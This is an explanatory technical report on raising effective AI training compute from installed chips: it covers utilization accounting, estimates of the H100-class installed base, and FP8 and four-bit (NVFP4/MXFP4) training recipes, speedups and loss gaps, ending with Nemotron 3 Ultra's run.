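# Getting more AI computing from chips already installed

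## What an installed fleet delivers

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is nearly all multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei make others. An accelerator performs thousands of multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor performs a handful. One Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, is rated at nearly a quadrillion operations per second. Cloud companies and AI developers install these chips by the thousand and keep them for years. An owner who needs more computing can buy more chips or get more work out of the ones already installed. Getting more from installed chips becomes attractive when money is tight or chips are scarce.

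A fleet does two kinds of work. The first, training, produces a model. The model starts as billions of arbitrary numbers, called parameters. The training program feeds it text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), compares its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. The average error is called the loss, and a lower loss generally means a more capable model. A large training run keeps thousands of chips working in sync for weeks or months.

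Inference, or serving, is the use of a finished model to answer requests. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, divides inference into two stages. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. In decode, they produce the answer one token at a time, and at every step they must read the model's parameters from memory again. For Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, they read about 500 gigabytes per step even at four bits per parameter. Many users can share each read, but memory speed still tends to limit decode speed. Faster arithmetic therefore speeds up training and prefill but may not speed up decode much.

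### Precision

Accelerators hold numbers in floating-point formats, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, a group of exponent bits gives the scale (which power of two), and a group of mantissa bits gives the digits. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. The eight exponent bits cover magnitudes from about 10⁻³⁸ to 10³⁸, the same range as an ordinary 32-bit number. The seven mantissa bits divide the interval between one power of two and the next into only 128 steps, so the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. If a training program adds 0.001 to a parameter that equals 1, the sum rounds back to 1 and the adjustment is lost. Developers therefore commonly keep a more precise copy of the parameters for the small adjustments and use BF16 for most of the multiplication.

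Numbers with fewer bits need smaller multiplying circuits and less data movement, so a chip can do more operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that peak speed usually scales inversely with the number of bits. The H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) in BF16 and about twice that in FP8, an eight-bit format. These figures are for dense tables of numbers. Nvidia's data sheets also list figures twice as high, which apply only if half the entries are zeros in a fixed pattern.

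The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation. H100-class chips, meaning the H100, the H200 (which has more memory) and the H800 (a version for China), have eight-bit arithmetic units but no four-bit ones. The next generation, Blackwell, has both.

### From chips to effective compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single multiplication or addition, and FLOP/s is the number per second. A chip's peak rate is the most FLOP/s it can do at a given precision according to its specification. No real training run gets there. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, give the accounting that links the specification to useful work:

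delivered model FLOP = chips × time × peak rate × MFU × goodput

MFU, or model FLOPs utilization, is the share of the peak rate that a run uses for operations the model mathematically needs. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and compute them again later. The chip executes those repeated operations, but MFU doesn't count them. Goodput is the share of the allotted time that goes into training, after subtracting the time lost to saving progress, recovering from failures and waiting for data.

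Take 1,000 H100s for 30 days, training in BF16 at 40% MFU and 90% goodput.

| Factor | Value | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips × time | 1,000 × 2,592,000 seconds | 2.59 × 10⁹ chip-seconds |
| Peak rate | 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| MFU | 0.40 | 1.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Goodput | 0.90 | 9.2 × 10²³ FLOP |

The fleet delivers 36% of what its specification promises on paper.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND FLOP. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, which comes to 2 FLOP, and working out how to adjust that parameter takes about 4 more. (The rule leaves out part of the computation that relates each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text.) By this rule, the 9.2 × 10²³ FLOP from the month of work above could train a model of 70 billion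 parameters on about 2.2 trillion tokens.

It could also train a smaller model on more text, or a larger one on less. Developers choose with the help of scaling laws, formulas that they fit to many small training runs and then extend to large ones. A standard form is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the error that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable, and A, B, α and β are constants that come out of the fit. More parameters shrink the second term and more tokens shrink the third. Both exponents are well below 1, so each further cut in the loss costs a growing multiple of the compute. For a fixed budget of 6ND, the formula picks out the N and D that give the lowest loss.

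Two models can spend the same FLOP and end at different losses, which is why delivered FLOP cannot be the last word. In a mixture of experts (MoE), each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, so the N in 6ND counts only the active parameters, the ones that a given token uses. Suppose an MoE reaches with 3 × 10²³ FLOP a loss for which a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, would need 9 × 10²³. Then each FLOP spent on the MoE has done the work of three. Effective compute is computing work counted in this way, by the model quality it buys:

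effective compute = delivered model FLOP × model efficiency

Model efficiency is measured relative to a reference, such as a dense model trained in BF16. Rounding can make an eight-bit run end with a slightly higher loss than the same run in sixteen bits. The scaling law gives the extra compute needed to make up the difference, and subtracting that compute from the gain accounts for the effect of rounding.

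The factors affect one another, so multiplying the best published gain for each gives a higher total than any fleet delivers. Suppose the owner of the 1,000 H100s switches from BF16 to FP8 and training goes 1.4 times faster. The peak rate doubles, so MFU against the new peak falls from 40% to 28% even though training is faster. An MFU figure is therefore meaningless unless the precision is given. MFU also depends on the model's design. Sarkar and colleagues point out that two models of equal predicted quality can differ several-fold in training speed on the same hardware.

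Gains also reach the owner at different times. Higher MFU, higher goodput or lower-precision arithmetic makes the fleet work faster immediately. Going from 40% to 50% MFU in BF16 would give the owner of those H100s 25% more model FLOP every month from now on. Keeping the chips for six years instead of a planned four yields 50% more work over their lifetime, provided they keep running as well, but the extra work comes only after the fourth year. A model design that needs fewer FLOP to reach the same loss doesn't change the hardware's output, but the owner gets more from each FLOP, including on any new chips they buy.

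### The installed base in late 2026

Nobody publishes a full count of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates sales from company revenue, chip prices and occasional disclosures. It converts those sales to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak eight-bit rate by the H100's, so a Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5.

The quarterly figures in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* add up to about 4.3 million H100s and H200s and 120,000 H800s by late October 2025. Quarterly sales peaked at almost 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2024 and dropped to about 127,000 a year later as buyers moved to Blackwell. In mid-2025, all types of chip together came to about 12.6 million H100-equivalents, so H100-class chips made up a third of the total.

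A year later, H100-class chips' share of total compute capacity had fallen to about 13%. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that total compute capacity grew 2.6 times over the year to mid-2026, which implies about 33 million H100-equivalents. The number of H100-class chips had barely changed, at about 4.4 million. Blackwell chips provided about half of the capacity, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, an account of the same estimate on the Russian technology site iXBT.

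The H100-class share has almost certainly kept falling. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold in the third quarter of 2026 would have added nine or ten million H100-equivalents, and the H100-class share would now be closer to a tenth.

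The 13% figure is rough. It combines two data releases and omits any H100-class chips that Nvidia sold after October 2025. Most of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate, though the ranges for Nvidia's chips are narrower. Epoch AI also counts deliveries, so its totals include retired chips and chips that are not yet running. At the end of 2025, it put sales to date at about 20 million H100-equivalents and the number in operation at about 16 million, assuming new chips take one quarter to start running. H100-class chips were mostly in place by then, so they made up about 28% of the working stock, compared with 22% of sales. The gap arises because sales are growing fast, which means that more of the newer chips are still waiting to be put to use.

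Serving needs a correction in the other direction. Li's figure of 4.6 times refers to an index of how many requests the world's chips could handle at once in long agent tasks, with 262,000 tokens of earlier text already in memory. On this index, one GB300, a late Blackwell chip, equals eight H200s, a much wider gap than in peak arithmetic. Darth Sahara reports that Blackwell accounts for about 73% of world capacity by this measure and the latest Google TPU for about 14%. That leaves about 13% for all other chips, including the H100 class. The index is theoretical, and when Epoch AI checked it on a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the calculated throughput.

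Doubling the output of every H100-class chip would thus have added only about 13% to the world's computing capacity in mid-2026, but some owners would have gained much more. IFP, a Washington think tank, counted 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters as mainly Hopper in December 2025, including the top seven. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. Many developers rent from companies like these, so those who can get more output from a chip often don't decide when to retire it.

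### Why owners may not simply buy more

Chips were hard to get for much of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that in the spring, on-demand rental capacity had sold out for every type of GPU and customers had already booked everything due to come online until August or September. It lists tight supplies of memory and the most advanced silicon wafers among the causes. Server makers raised prices by more than their own costs had risen, which led some operators to delay or drop new installations. SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals and has an interest in a lively market, but Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) also reports, in its November 18 version, that demand still exceeded supply.

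Money is a less certain constraint. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one part of the financial system has become more likely to spread to others. It adds that AI investment may be pushing up real interest rates around the world. A credit squeeze on AI is possible, but lenders had not pulled back. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected the largest cloud companies to more than double their bond issues for AI in 2026, to over $305 billion, or about 8% of all bond borrowing by investment-grade companies.

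How much an owner should care about old chips depends heavily on whether growth in the world's AI computing capacity slows. That capacity is growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, so a method that doubled the output of every installed chip would match less than nine months of buying. If more expensive credit or scarce memory cut growth to a factor of 1.4 a year, the same doubling would match about two years of buying.

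## Eight-bit training on H100-class chips

An H100's peak rate is twice as high in FP8 as in BF16, so an owner who still trains in BF16 might train much faster by switching to FP8, without buying anything. The speedup depends mostly on the model's design and on how much work it takes to keep eight-bit numbers accurate enough for training.

### Two formats and a scale factor

*FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic et al., 2022) describes the two eight-bit formats that H100-class chips use, E4M3 and E5M2. The names give the number of exponent (E) and mantissa (M) bits.

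| | E4M3 | E5M2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest value | 448 | 57,344 |
| Smallest positive value | 0.002 | 0.000015 |
| Next number after 1 | 1.125 | 1.25 |

Between one power of two and the next, E4M3 has eight steps and E5M2 four, against BF16's 128.

Most of a language model's arithmetic happens in linear layers, which multiply a table of activations (the intermediate values computed for each token) by a table of weights (the model's parameters). Training needs three table multiplications per layer. One makes the prediction, one passes error signals, called gradients, back to the previous layer, and one works out how to change the weights. Micikevicius and colleagues recommend E4M3 for weights and activations, where precision matters more, and E5M2 for gradients, which need the wider range.

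Even the wider range is too narrow for raw values. A gradient of one millionth, for example, rounds to zero in both formats. Training software therefore multiplies each table of numbers, or tensor, by a scale factor before rounding, so that the largest entry lands near the format's maximum. It divides the factor out after the matrix multiplication.

Micikevicius and colleagues trained language models of up to 175 billion parameters in FP8, with one scale factor per tensor, and got almost the same results as in 16 bits. For a model of 22 billion parameters, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 7.24 in FP8 and 7.21 in 16 bits. However, they only simulated FP8, by rounding the inputs to values that FP8 can hold and then doing the arithmetic in 16-bit formats. The experiment therefore couldn't reveal problems in how a real chip adds up the products, such as the one Hopper turned out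 to have.

### Scaling by blocks

A single scale factor works badly when a tensor contains a few very large values. If the largest entry is 100, the scale factor for E4M3 is 448/100, or 4.48. An entry of 0.0002 then becomes 0.0009, which is less than half the smallest positive value, so it rounds to zero. Giving each run of 128 neighbouring entries its own scale factor limits this problem to the runs that contain the large values. If the largest entry in the small entry's run is 0.01, the factor is 44,800, and the small entry becomes 8.96, which rounds to 9, an error of about half a percent.

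Block scaling makes the chip find more maxima, store more factors and apply them partway through each multiplication. Hopper's matrix units can't apply block factors, so software has to do it. The slowdown over a whole training run can be small. Nvidia's *Performance*, a page of benchmark results for its training software, lists 330 TFLOP/s per chip for the DeepSeek-V3 design on 1,024 H100s with DeepSeek's block sizes, and 338 with the default scaling.

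### DeepSeek-V3's recipe

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s and 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The model is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the FP8 method in detail. For the forward multiplication in a linear layer, it works like this:

1. The chip takes 128 activations belonging to one token, finds the largest, and computes a scale factor from it. Weights get one factor per square of 128 × 128.
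2. It applies the factors and rounds everything to E4M3. DeepSeek uses E4M3 for gradients too, because values in a small block rarely need E5M2's range.
3. The matrix units multiply the FP8 numbers and add up the products.
4. After every 128 products, the chip moves the partial sum to its general-purpose units, undoes the scaling there, and adds the result to a running total in 32 bits.
5. It writes out the finished total in a 16-bit or 32-bit format.

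Step 4 addresses Hopper's imprecise addition. Each number in the output is a sum of thousands of products, and Hopper's matrix units keep only about 14 bits while adding. As the sum grows, the low-order digits of each new product are lost. When DeepSeek multiplied two random matrices with 4,096 products per sum, the largest relative error was nearly 2%. Moving the sum every 128 products removes most of this error. The scale factors change at the same interval, so the same interruption can be used to apply them. While one group of threads moves its sums, another keeps the matrix units busy.

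DeepSeek keeps several parts of the model in BF16 or 32 bits: the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, the gate that picks experts, normalization, and attention (which relates each token to earlier ones). The copy of the weights that training adjusts stays in 32 bits.

DeepSeek tested FP8 by training two smaller models in both formats, one with 16 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and one with 230 billion on about 0.9 trillion. The FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, which DeepSeek considers to be within the random variation between runs. But when DeepSeek scaled activation gradients in 128 × 128 squares, like the weights, the 16-billion-parameter model diverged, meaning that training broke down. DeepSeek suspects that gradients differ so much from token to token that a square covering 128 tokens always contains outliers.

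Others have since found similar loss gaps. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, gives a gap that averaged about 0.1% and never exceeded 0.25% over 900 billion tokens. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs*, measured a gap of 0.29% on a 16-billion-parameter model after 160 billion tokens. The evidence for using eight-bit training in linear layers is good, at least with block scaling and with the sensitive parts kept at higher precision.

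Training with eight-bit attention is harder. In *Delta-Matching*, Tang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 1.67 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens with different versions of attention. The final validation loss was 1.418 with 16-bit attention and 1.611 with the FP8 attention in Nvidia's software library, a gap far larger than any in the previous paragraph.

Tang and colleagues traced the failure to a shortcut in how standard software computes attention's gradients. Attention gives every earlier token a score and turns the scores into shares that add up to one. Raising all the scores equally leaves the shares unchanged, so the gradients of one token's scores must add up to zero. The software ensures this by subtracting a correction, which it computes from the output saved during the forward pass. In FP8, the forward and backward passes round their numbers differently, so the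 correction is slightly wrong and leaves a small error at every step. A model of 569 million parameters showed only a modest gap, and larger ones tracked the 16-bit run at first and then got worse, so a short test on a small model would have missed the problem. When Tang and colleagues computed the correction from the numbers the backward pass uses, the loss was 1.416, as good as in 16 bits. The large FP8 training systems they review all keep the core of attention in higher precision.

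### Why twice the peak isn't twice the speed

FP8 speeds up only part of a training step. Suppose the multiplications that can move to FP8 take 70% of a step's time in BF16, and that they take half as long in FP8. The step then takes 0.30 + 0.70/2 = 0.65 of its former time, so the run is 1/0.65, or about 1.54, times as fast.

In practice, FP8 multiplications run about 1.7 times as fast, rather than twice as fast, according to a figure Tang and colleagues cite from Nvidia's Transformer Engine, the software that handles FP8 on its chips. At that rate, the whole run is 1.40 times as fast. If converting numbers to and from FP8 adds another 5% of the original step time, the run's speedup drops to 1.31.

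The other 30% includes attention, normalization, updating the weights and waiting for data from other chips. Some of this work would gain little from FP8 even if the lower precision were numerically safe. For instance, attention needs many exponentials, which an H100 computes at about 3.9 TFLOP/s in almost any precision.

### Measured speeds on dense models

The best direct comparison is *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, SemiAnalysis, 2025), which reports runs of the same dense models in BF16 and FP8 on an H100 cluster owned by Nvidia. It gives model FLOPs utilization (MFU), which can be multiplied by the peak rate (989 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 1,979 in FP8) to get the speed.

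| Model | H100s | MFU in BF16 | MFU in FP8 | TFLOP/s per chip, BF16 → FP8 | Speed ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 175B | 128 | 54% | 39.5% | 534 → 782 | 1.46 |
| Llama 3 405B | 576 to 2,304 | 54% | 43% | 534 → 851 | 1.59 |
| Llama 3 70B | 64 | 54.5% | 38.1% | 539 → 754 | 1.40 |
| Llama 3 70B | about 2,048 | 53.7% | 35.5% | 531 → 703 | 1.32 |

MFU falls in every row because FP8 doubles the peak speed but less than doubles the actual training speed. Measured against the BF16 peak, the FP8 run of GPT-3 would have an MFU of 79%. An operator who watched only MFU would wrongly conclude that the switch was a mistake. Energy use per token reflects the improvement, falling from 3.63 joules in BF16 to 2.46 in FP8 when training GPT-3.

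The ratio of 1.59 for the largest model may be a little high. Nvidia later listed 784 TFLOP/s for Llama 3.1 405B in FP8 on 1,024 H100s, which would make the ratio about 1.47 if BF16 speed were unchanged. Nvidia's later figure for the 70B model, 736 TFLOP/s, is close to the one in the table. These runs all used Nvidia's own tuned software, so an ordinary owner should probably expect a ratio in the lower half of the range from 1.3 to 1.6.

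### Mixtures of experts gain much less

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, chips spend more of each step sending tokens to the experts that will process them, and the multiplications are smaller. Nvidia's FP8 run of Qwen3 235B, an open MoE, on 256 H100s reaches 238 TFLOP/s per chip. That is only a quarter of the BF16 peak, so faster arithmetic is unlikely to help much.

Converting between number formats can then use up the gain. *FP8-Flow-MoE* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports up to twelve conversions in one forward and backward pass through an MoE layer built the way DeepSeek describes. Some are needed because the forward multiplication sums over the values within each token, while the one that produces weight gradients sums over tokens. The software therefore has to convert the activations back to higher precision, transpose them and round them again in blocks that run across tokens.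 Conversion also adds time when chips exchange data. In one test, sending activations between chips took 1.28 milliseconds in BF16 and 0.91 in FP8, but converting them before and after took another 0.18, which reduced the speedup from 1.41x to 1.18x.

Wang and colleagues at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou then trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 design on 256 Hopper GPUs, varying the number of chips over which they spread the experts. "Standard FP8" here means Nvidia's block-scaled version, which does the multiplications in FP8 and leaves the rest of the program in BF16. The team's own version cuts the number of conversions from twelve to two.

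| Chips sharing the experts | BF16, tokens per second per chip | Standard FP8 | FP8 with two conversions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 1,109 | 1,146 (+3%) | 1,176 (+6%) |
| 16 | 939 | 938 (0%) | 1,012 (+8%) |
| 32 | 671 | 644 (−4%) | 779 (+16%) |

The 16% gain came in the slowest setting, which an owner would avoid if possible. Both formats ran fastest with eight chips sharing the experts and less recomputation of intermediate results. In that setting, BF16 reached 1,178 tokens per second and the improved FP8 version reached 1,193, a gain of about 1%. FP8 also used less memory, 56 gigabytes per chip compared with 64 for BF16. Wang and colleagues ran these tests without overlapping communication and computation. With overlap, arithmetic would take up more of each step, and FP8 might gain more.

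Zhang and colleagues, from the same lab, found standard FP8 3% faster than BF16 on a 671-billion-parameter model and 6% slower on a 236-billion-parameter one, with the same recomputation in both formats. *Every Activation Boosted* reports a better result for Ling-1T, "roughly a +15% MFU gain." Both runs must have been measured against the same peak, because the FP8 peak is twice the BF16 peak, and a 15% higher MFU against it would mean a run 2.3 times as fast. The gain is therefore most likely about 15% more throughput. Even on Blackwell chips, whose matrix units apply block factors themselves, Nvidia's figures for DeepSeek-V3 show FP8 only 1.28 times as fast as BF16 on the GB200 and 1.13 times on the GB300. For an MoE on H100-class chips, anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 15% is plausible.

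### Who can still make the switch

Nvidia's software supported FP8 training before DeepSeek-V3, but according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper on the model's hardware, no large open model had used it. At least one closed model, Inflection-2 (2023), had used it, according to Wang, Su and colleagues. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that if the early methods had been stable enough to save money, DeepSeek would not have needed to write its own low-level code. In *InfiR2*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) still blamed slow adoption on the lack of a complete open recipe.

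The broadest count of training formats is Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025). It describes FP8 training as "now emerging" in May 2025 and projects that FP8 could become the standard by about 2028 if it spreads as the 16-bit formats did. However, Epoch AI could identify the training format of only 272 of 837 notable models, and the rest include many of the best-known recent ones.

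By 2026, software tools were no longer much of an obstacle to eight-bit training. Four of the five models that Nvidia lists for H100s in version 26.02.01 of its training software run in FP8. Some developers already train with fewer than eight bits. Tang and colleagues note that Nvidia trained its Nemotron 3 models on up to 25 trillion tokens, mainly in NVFP4, a four-bit format for Blackwell chips.

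The largest developers have probably taken most of this gain already. They rarely disclose their formats, but Epoch AI finds that early adopters of a new format tend to be near the top in training compute, and a company with thousands of H100s has good reason to pay for the engineering. Owners who train dense models with older BF16 code, such as smaller companies and university groups, have the most left to gain. They can expect training to run 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. Owners who train mixture-of-experts models in BF16 should test FP8 on their own model first, because the standard version may be no faster than BF16.

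For those who already use FP8, attention is the main part left to convert. Tang and colleagues' corrected FP8 attention runs faster on an H100 than the best 16-bit version they compared it with, but they have tested its training quality only on models of up to about five billion parameters.

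## Four-bit training and the chips that support it

On Blackwell chips, going from eight bits to four raises the peak rate again. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia's report on its four-bit training method, puts a GB200's four-bit peak at four times its BF16 peak and a GB300's at six times. H100-class chips lack four-bit units, so their owners can use four-bit numbers only to save memory and network traffic.

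### What four bits can hold

The usual four-bit format is E2M1, with one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit. It can hold zero and seven magnitudes, each with either sign:

0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6

A value of 2.4 rounds to 2, an error of 17%, and anything below 0.25 rounds to zero. A scale factor can stretch or shrink this grid to fit a block of numbers, but it can't add points to it.

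Suppose a block holds eight numbers (real blocks hold 16 or 32) and the largest is 12. Dividing every number by 2 brings the largest to 6, the highest value on the grid.

| | | | | | | | | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | −1.4 | 12 |
| Divided by 2 | 0.15 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.45 | −0.7 | 6 |
| Rounded to E2M1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 6 |
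| Multiplied by 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 12 |

The outlier keeps its exact value, but the other seven numbers all become 0, 1 or −1. If the last number had been 1.5, the scale factor would have been 0.25, and the other seven would have become 0.25, −0.75, 0.375, 1, −0.25, 1 and −1.5. In E4M3, the eight-bit format, every number in the original block would stay within 5% of its true value.

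### MXFP4 and NVFP4

Blackwell chips support two four-bit formats. Both store E2M1 numbers and differ only in their scale factors. MXFP4, an open industry standard, gives each block of 32 numbers one scale factor, which has to be a power of two. NVFP4, Nvidia's own format, uses blocks of 16, so an outlier reduces the precision of fewer other numbers. Its scale factors are E4M3 numbers, which can fit the values in a block more closely than powers of two can.

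For example, if the largest number in a block is 3.4, the ideal factor is 3.4/6, or about 0.567. The nearest factors MXFP4 allows are 0.5 and 1, and software usually rounds up, because with 0.5 the largest number would exceed the grid's maximum. With a factor of 1, 3.4 rounds to 3, an error of 12%, and the block never uses the grid's two highest values. E4M3 can represent 0.5625, so 3.4 rounds to 3.375 and the block uses the whole grid.

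NVFP4 uses more memory than MXFP4 because its scale factors add half a bit per number instead of a quarter of a bit. Those factors are stored in E4M3, which covers a much narrower range than MXFP4's powers of two from 2⁻¹²⁷ to 2¹²⁷, so NVFP4 also needs a second, 32-bit factor for the whole tensor. To compute that factor, the chip has to read the tensor from memory one extra time.

### Nvidia's recipe

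Even with better scale factors, Nvidia's models diverged early in training when the company put every linear layer into NVFP4 and changed nothing else. The recipe in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* adds four safeguards.

The most important technique is to leave about 15% of the linear layers in BF16, most of them at the end of the network, where rounding caused the largest errors in the weight gradients. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, training converged when the last four blocks of layers stayed in BF16, but not when the first four did. Attention, normalization and the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back also keep their usual 16 or 32 bits.

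Some models may need fewer exceptions. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a small model with an unusual looped design, trained on 4.5 trillion tokens with even its first and last layers in NVFP4. Attention looks harder to convert. In *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), two runs used MXFP4 for the step that combines information from earlier tokens. Both drifted from otherwise identical FP8 runs after about 0.1 billion tokens, and their loss later began to rise. The FP8 runs were still stable at 55 billion tokens.

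Two-dimensional scaling keeps the weights the same in the forward and backward passes. The forward pass reads a table of weights along its rows and the backward pass reads it along its columns, and the blocks of weights that share a scaling factor have to run in the same direction as the reading. A weight of 0.4 could then round to 0.375 in a row block whose largest entry is 1.5, and to zero in a column block whose largest entry is 12. The backward pass would compute gradients for a slightly different model from the one that made the prediction. Nvidia therefore gives each 16 × 16 square of weights a single factor, so each weight rounds to the same value in both directions. Activations and gradients keep blocks of 16 in a line, because finer scaling matters more for them than consistency.

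Random Hadamard transforms deal with outliers. A Hadamard transform replaces a group of numbers with sums and differences of all of them. For the four numbers 0.5, −0.5, 1 and 12, the transform gives 6.5, −5, −6.5 and 6. The largest magnitude drops from 12 to 6.5, so the scale factor, and with it the rounding step, is about half as big. In a group of 16, which is the size Nvidia uses, a lone outlier shrinks to a quarter. If the program transforms both tables in a multiplication, the transforms cancel:

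(AH)(HᵀB) = AB

The result would be exact without the rounding in between. The "random" part is a set of random sign flips, which make it less likely that a pattern of outliers lines up with the transform and survives it.

Nvidia uses the transform only when computing weight gradients. The other two multiplications involve the weights, and transforming the weights would undo the consistency that the square blocks provide. On the 1.2-billion-parameter model, transforming the inputs of those two multiplications made the results worse.

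Stochastic rounding removes the bias that ordinary rounding adds to gradients. Suppose a scaled gradient equals 0.1. Ordinary rounding turns it into 0 every time, so a small gradient that recurs over many steps never changes the weight. Stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 one time in five and into 0 otherwise, which averages out to 0.1 over many steps. However, each individual result is less accurate, and when Nvidia tried the method on weights or activations, training diverged.

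Nvidia tested the safeguards on a 12-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 3.43 trillion tokens. It weakened or removed them one at a time and continued training, and the loss got worse each time. Shrinking the Hadamard groups from 16 numbers to 4, or leaving out the random signs, hurt this model but made no visible difference to a 1.2-billion-parameter one. Tests on small models can therefore miss such problems, as they can with eight-bit attention.

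### How good the models are

In its main test, Nvidia trained the 12-billion-parameter model twice on 10 trillion tokens, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The model combines attention with Mamba layers, which carry a running summary of the text forward. The loss gap between the two runs stayed below 1% for the first 80% of training. It widened to slightly more than 1.5% over the last 20%, while the program gradually reduced the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights.

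The gap barely showed in most test scores. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The NVFP4 model was slightly ahead on mathematics (86.9 against 86.2 on average) and behind on coding (56.7 against 59.5). Nvidia suspects noise in the coding result, because the score on one of the two coding tests dropped at the last checkpoint, but the NVFP4 model was also 2.5 points behind on the other test.

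Most of the loss gap comes from rounding in the forward pass. When Nvidia switched only the forward pass to BF16 for the last 18% of training, the gap shrank from 1.5% to 0.5%. This moved about 6% of the run's total computation to higher precision.

Nvidia also compared the two four-bit formats by training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with each. Loss was about 1.5% higher than with BF16 for NVFP4 and about 2.5% higher for MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss, which would cancel much of the speedup from using four bits.

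AMD, whose chips use MXFP4, reports a contrary result. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter MoE model to a fixed loss. With Nvidia's safeguards, both four-bit formats took 20% more steps than BF16. The AMD team then addressed what it calls oscillation, in which a weight near the boundary between two grid values can flip back and forth between them even though its precise copy hardly moves. Every 200 steps, the team's program finds weights whose rounded value has moved more than four times as far as the precise copy, and resets the precise copy to the rounded value. With this fix, MXFP4 needed only 5% more steps than BF16.

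I would put more weight on Nvidia's comparison, if the question is which format to use for a long run.

The AMD runs used only about two billion tokens, compared with Nvidia's trillion. Wang and colleagues checked the loss only every 768 steps, so a difference of 5% amounts to a single checkpoint. They also simulated the four-bit arithmetic on older chips and reported no NVFP4 run with the oscillation fix. A third comparison, in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), falls in between. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens in Nvidia's standard NVFP4 ended with a loss 1.3% above BF16, or 0.9% above with the last four blocks in BF16. The best MXFP4 version ended 2.1% above BF16, or 6.5% above without Hadamard transforms.

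### Nemotron 3 Ultra

Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest four-bit training run with a detailed public record. Nvidia trained a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, on 20 trillion tokens using the NVFP4 recipe. It kept the attention layers, the last 15% of the network, and several other parts in higher precision.

A second full run in BF16 would have been very expensive, so Nvidia estimated the loss gap from short BF16 runs. It copied the four-bit model at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched each copy to BF16 and trained it for another 74 billion tokens. On average, the four-bit run's loss was less than 0.4% higher than that of the BF16 copies, a smaller gap than Nvidia had seen on smaller models.

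This probably understates the true gap. Each branch starts from a model already trained on trillions of tokens in four-bit precision and has little time to recover from any harm. In the first two branches, the gap was still growing, from just under 0.3% right after the switch to about 0.34% at the end. In the third, it fell to 0.03%, but only because both versions were becoming unstable. The branches also seem to miss the final stage of training, when the learning rate falls, which is when the 12-billion-parameter model's gap widened.

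The run broke down twice. The first divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens, came from a separate change. To speed up communication between chips, Nvidia had started adding up the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of 32 bits. The model's extra prediction heads make only small contributions to those gradients, and BF16's seven mantissa bits were too few to preserve them. Nvidia went back to an earlier checkpoint and restored the 32-bit sums, and training recovered.

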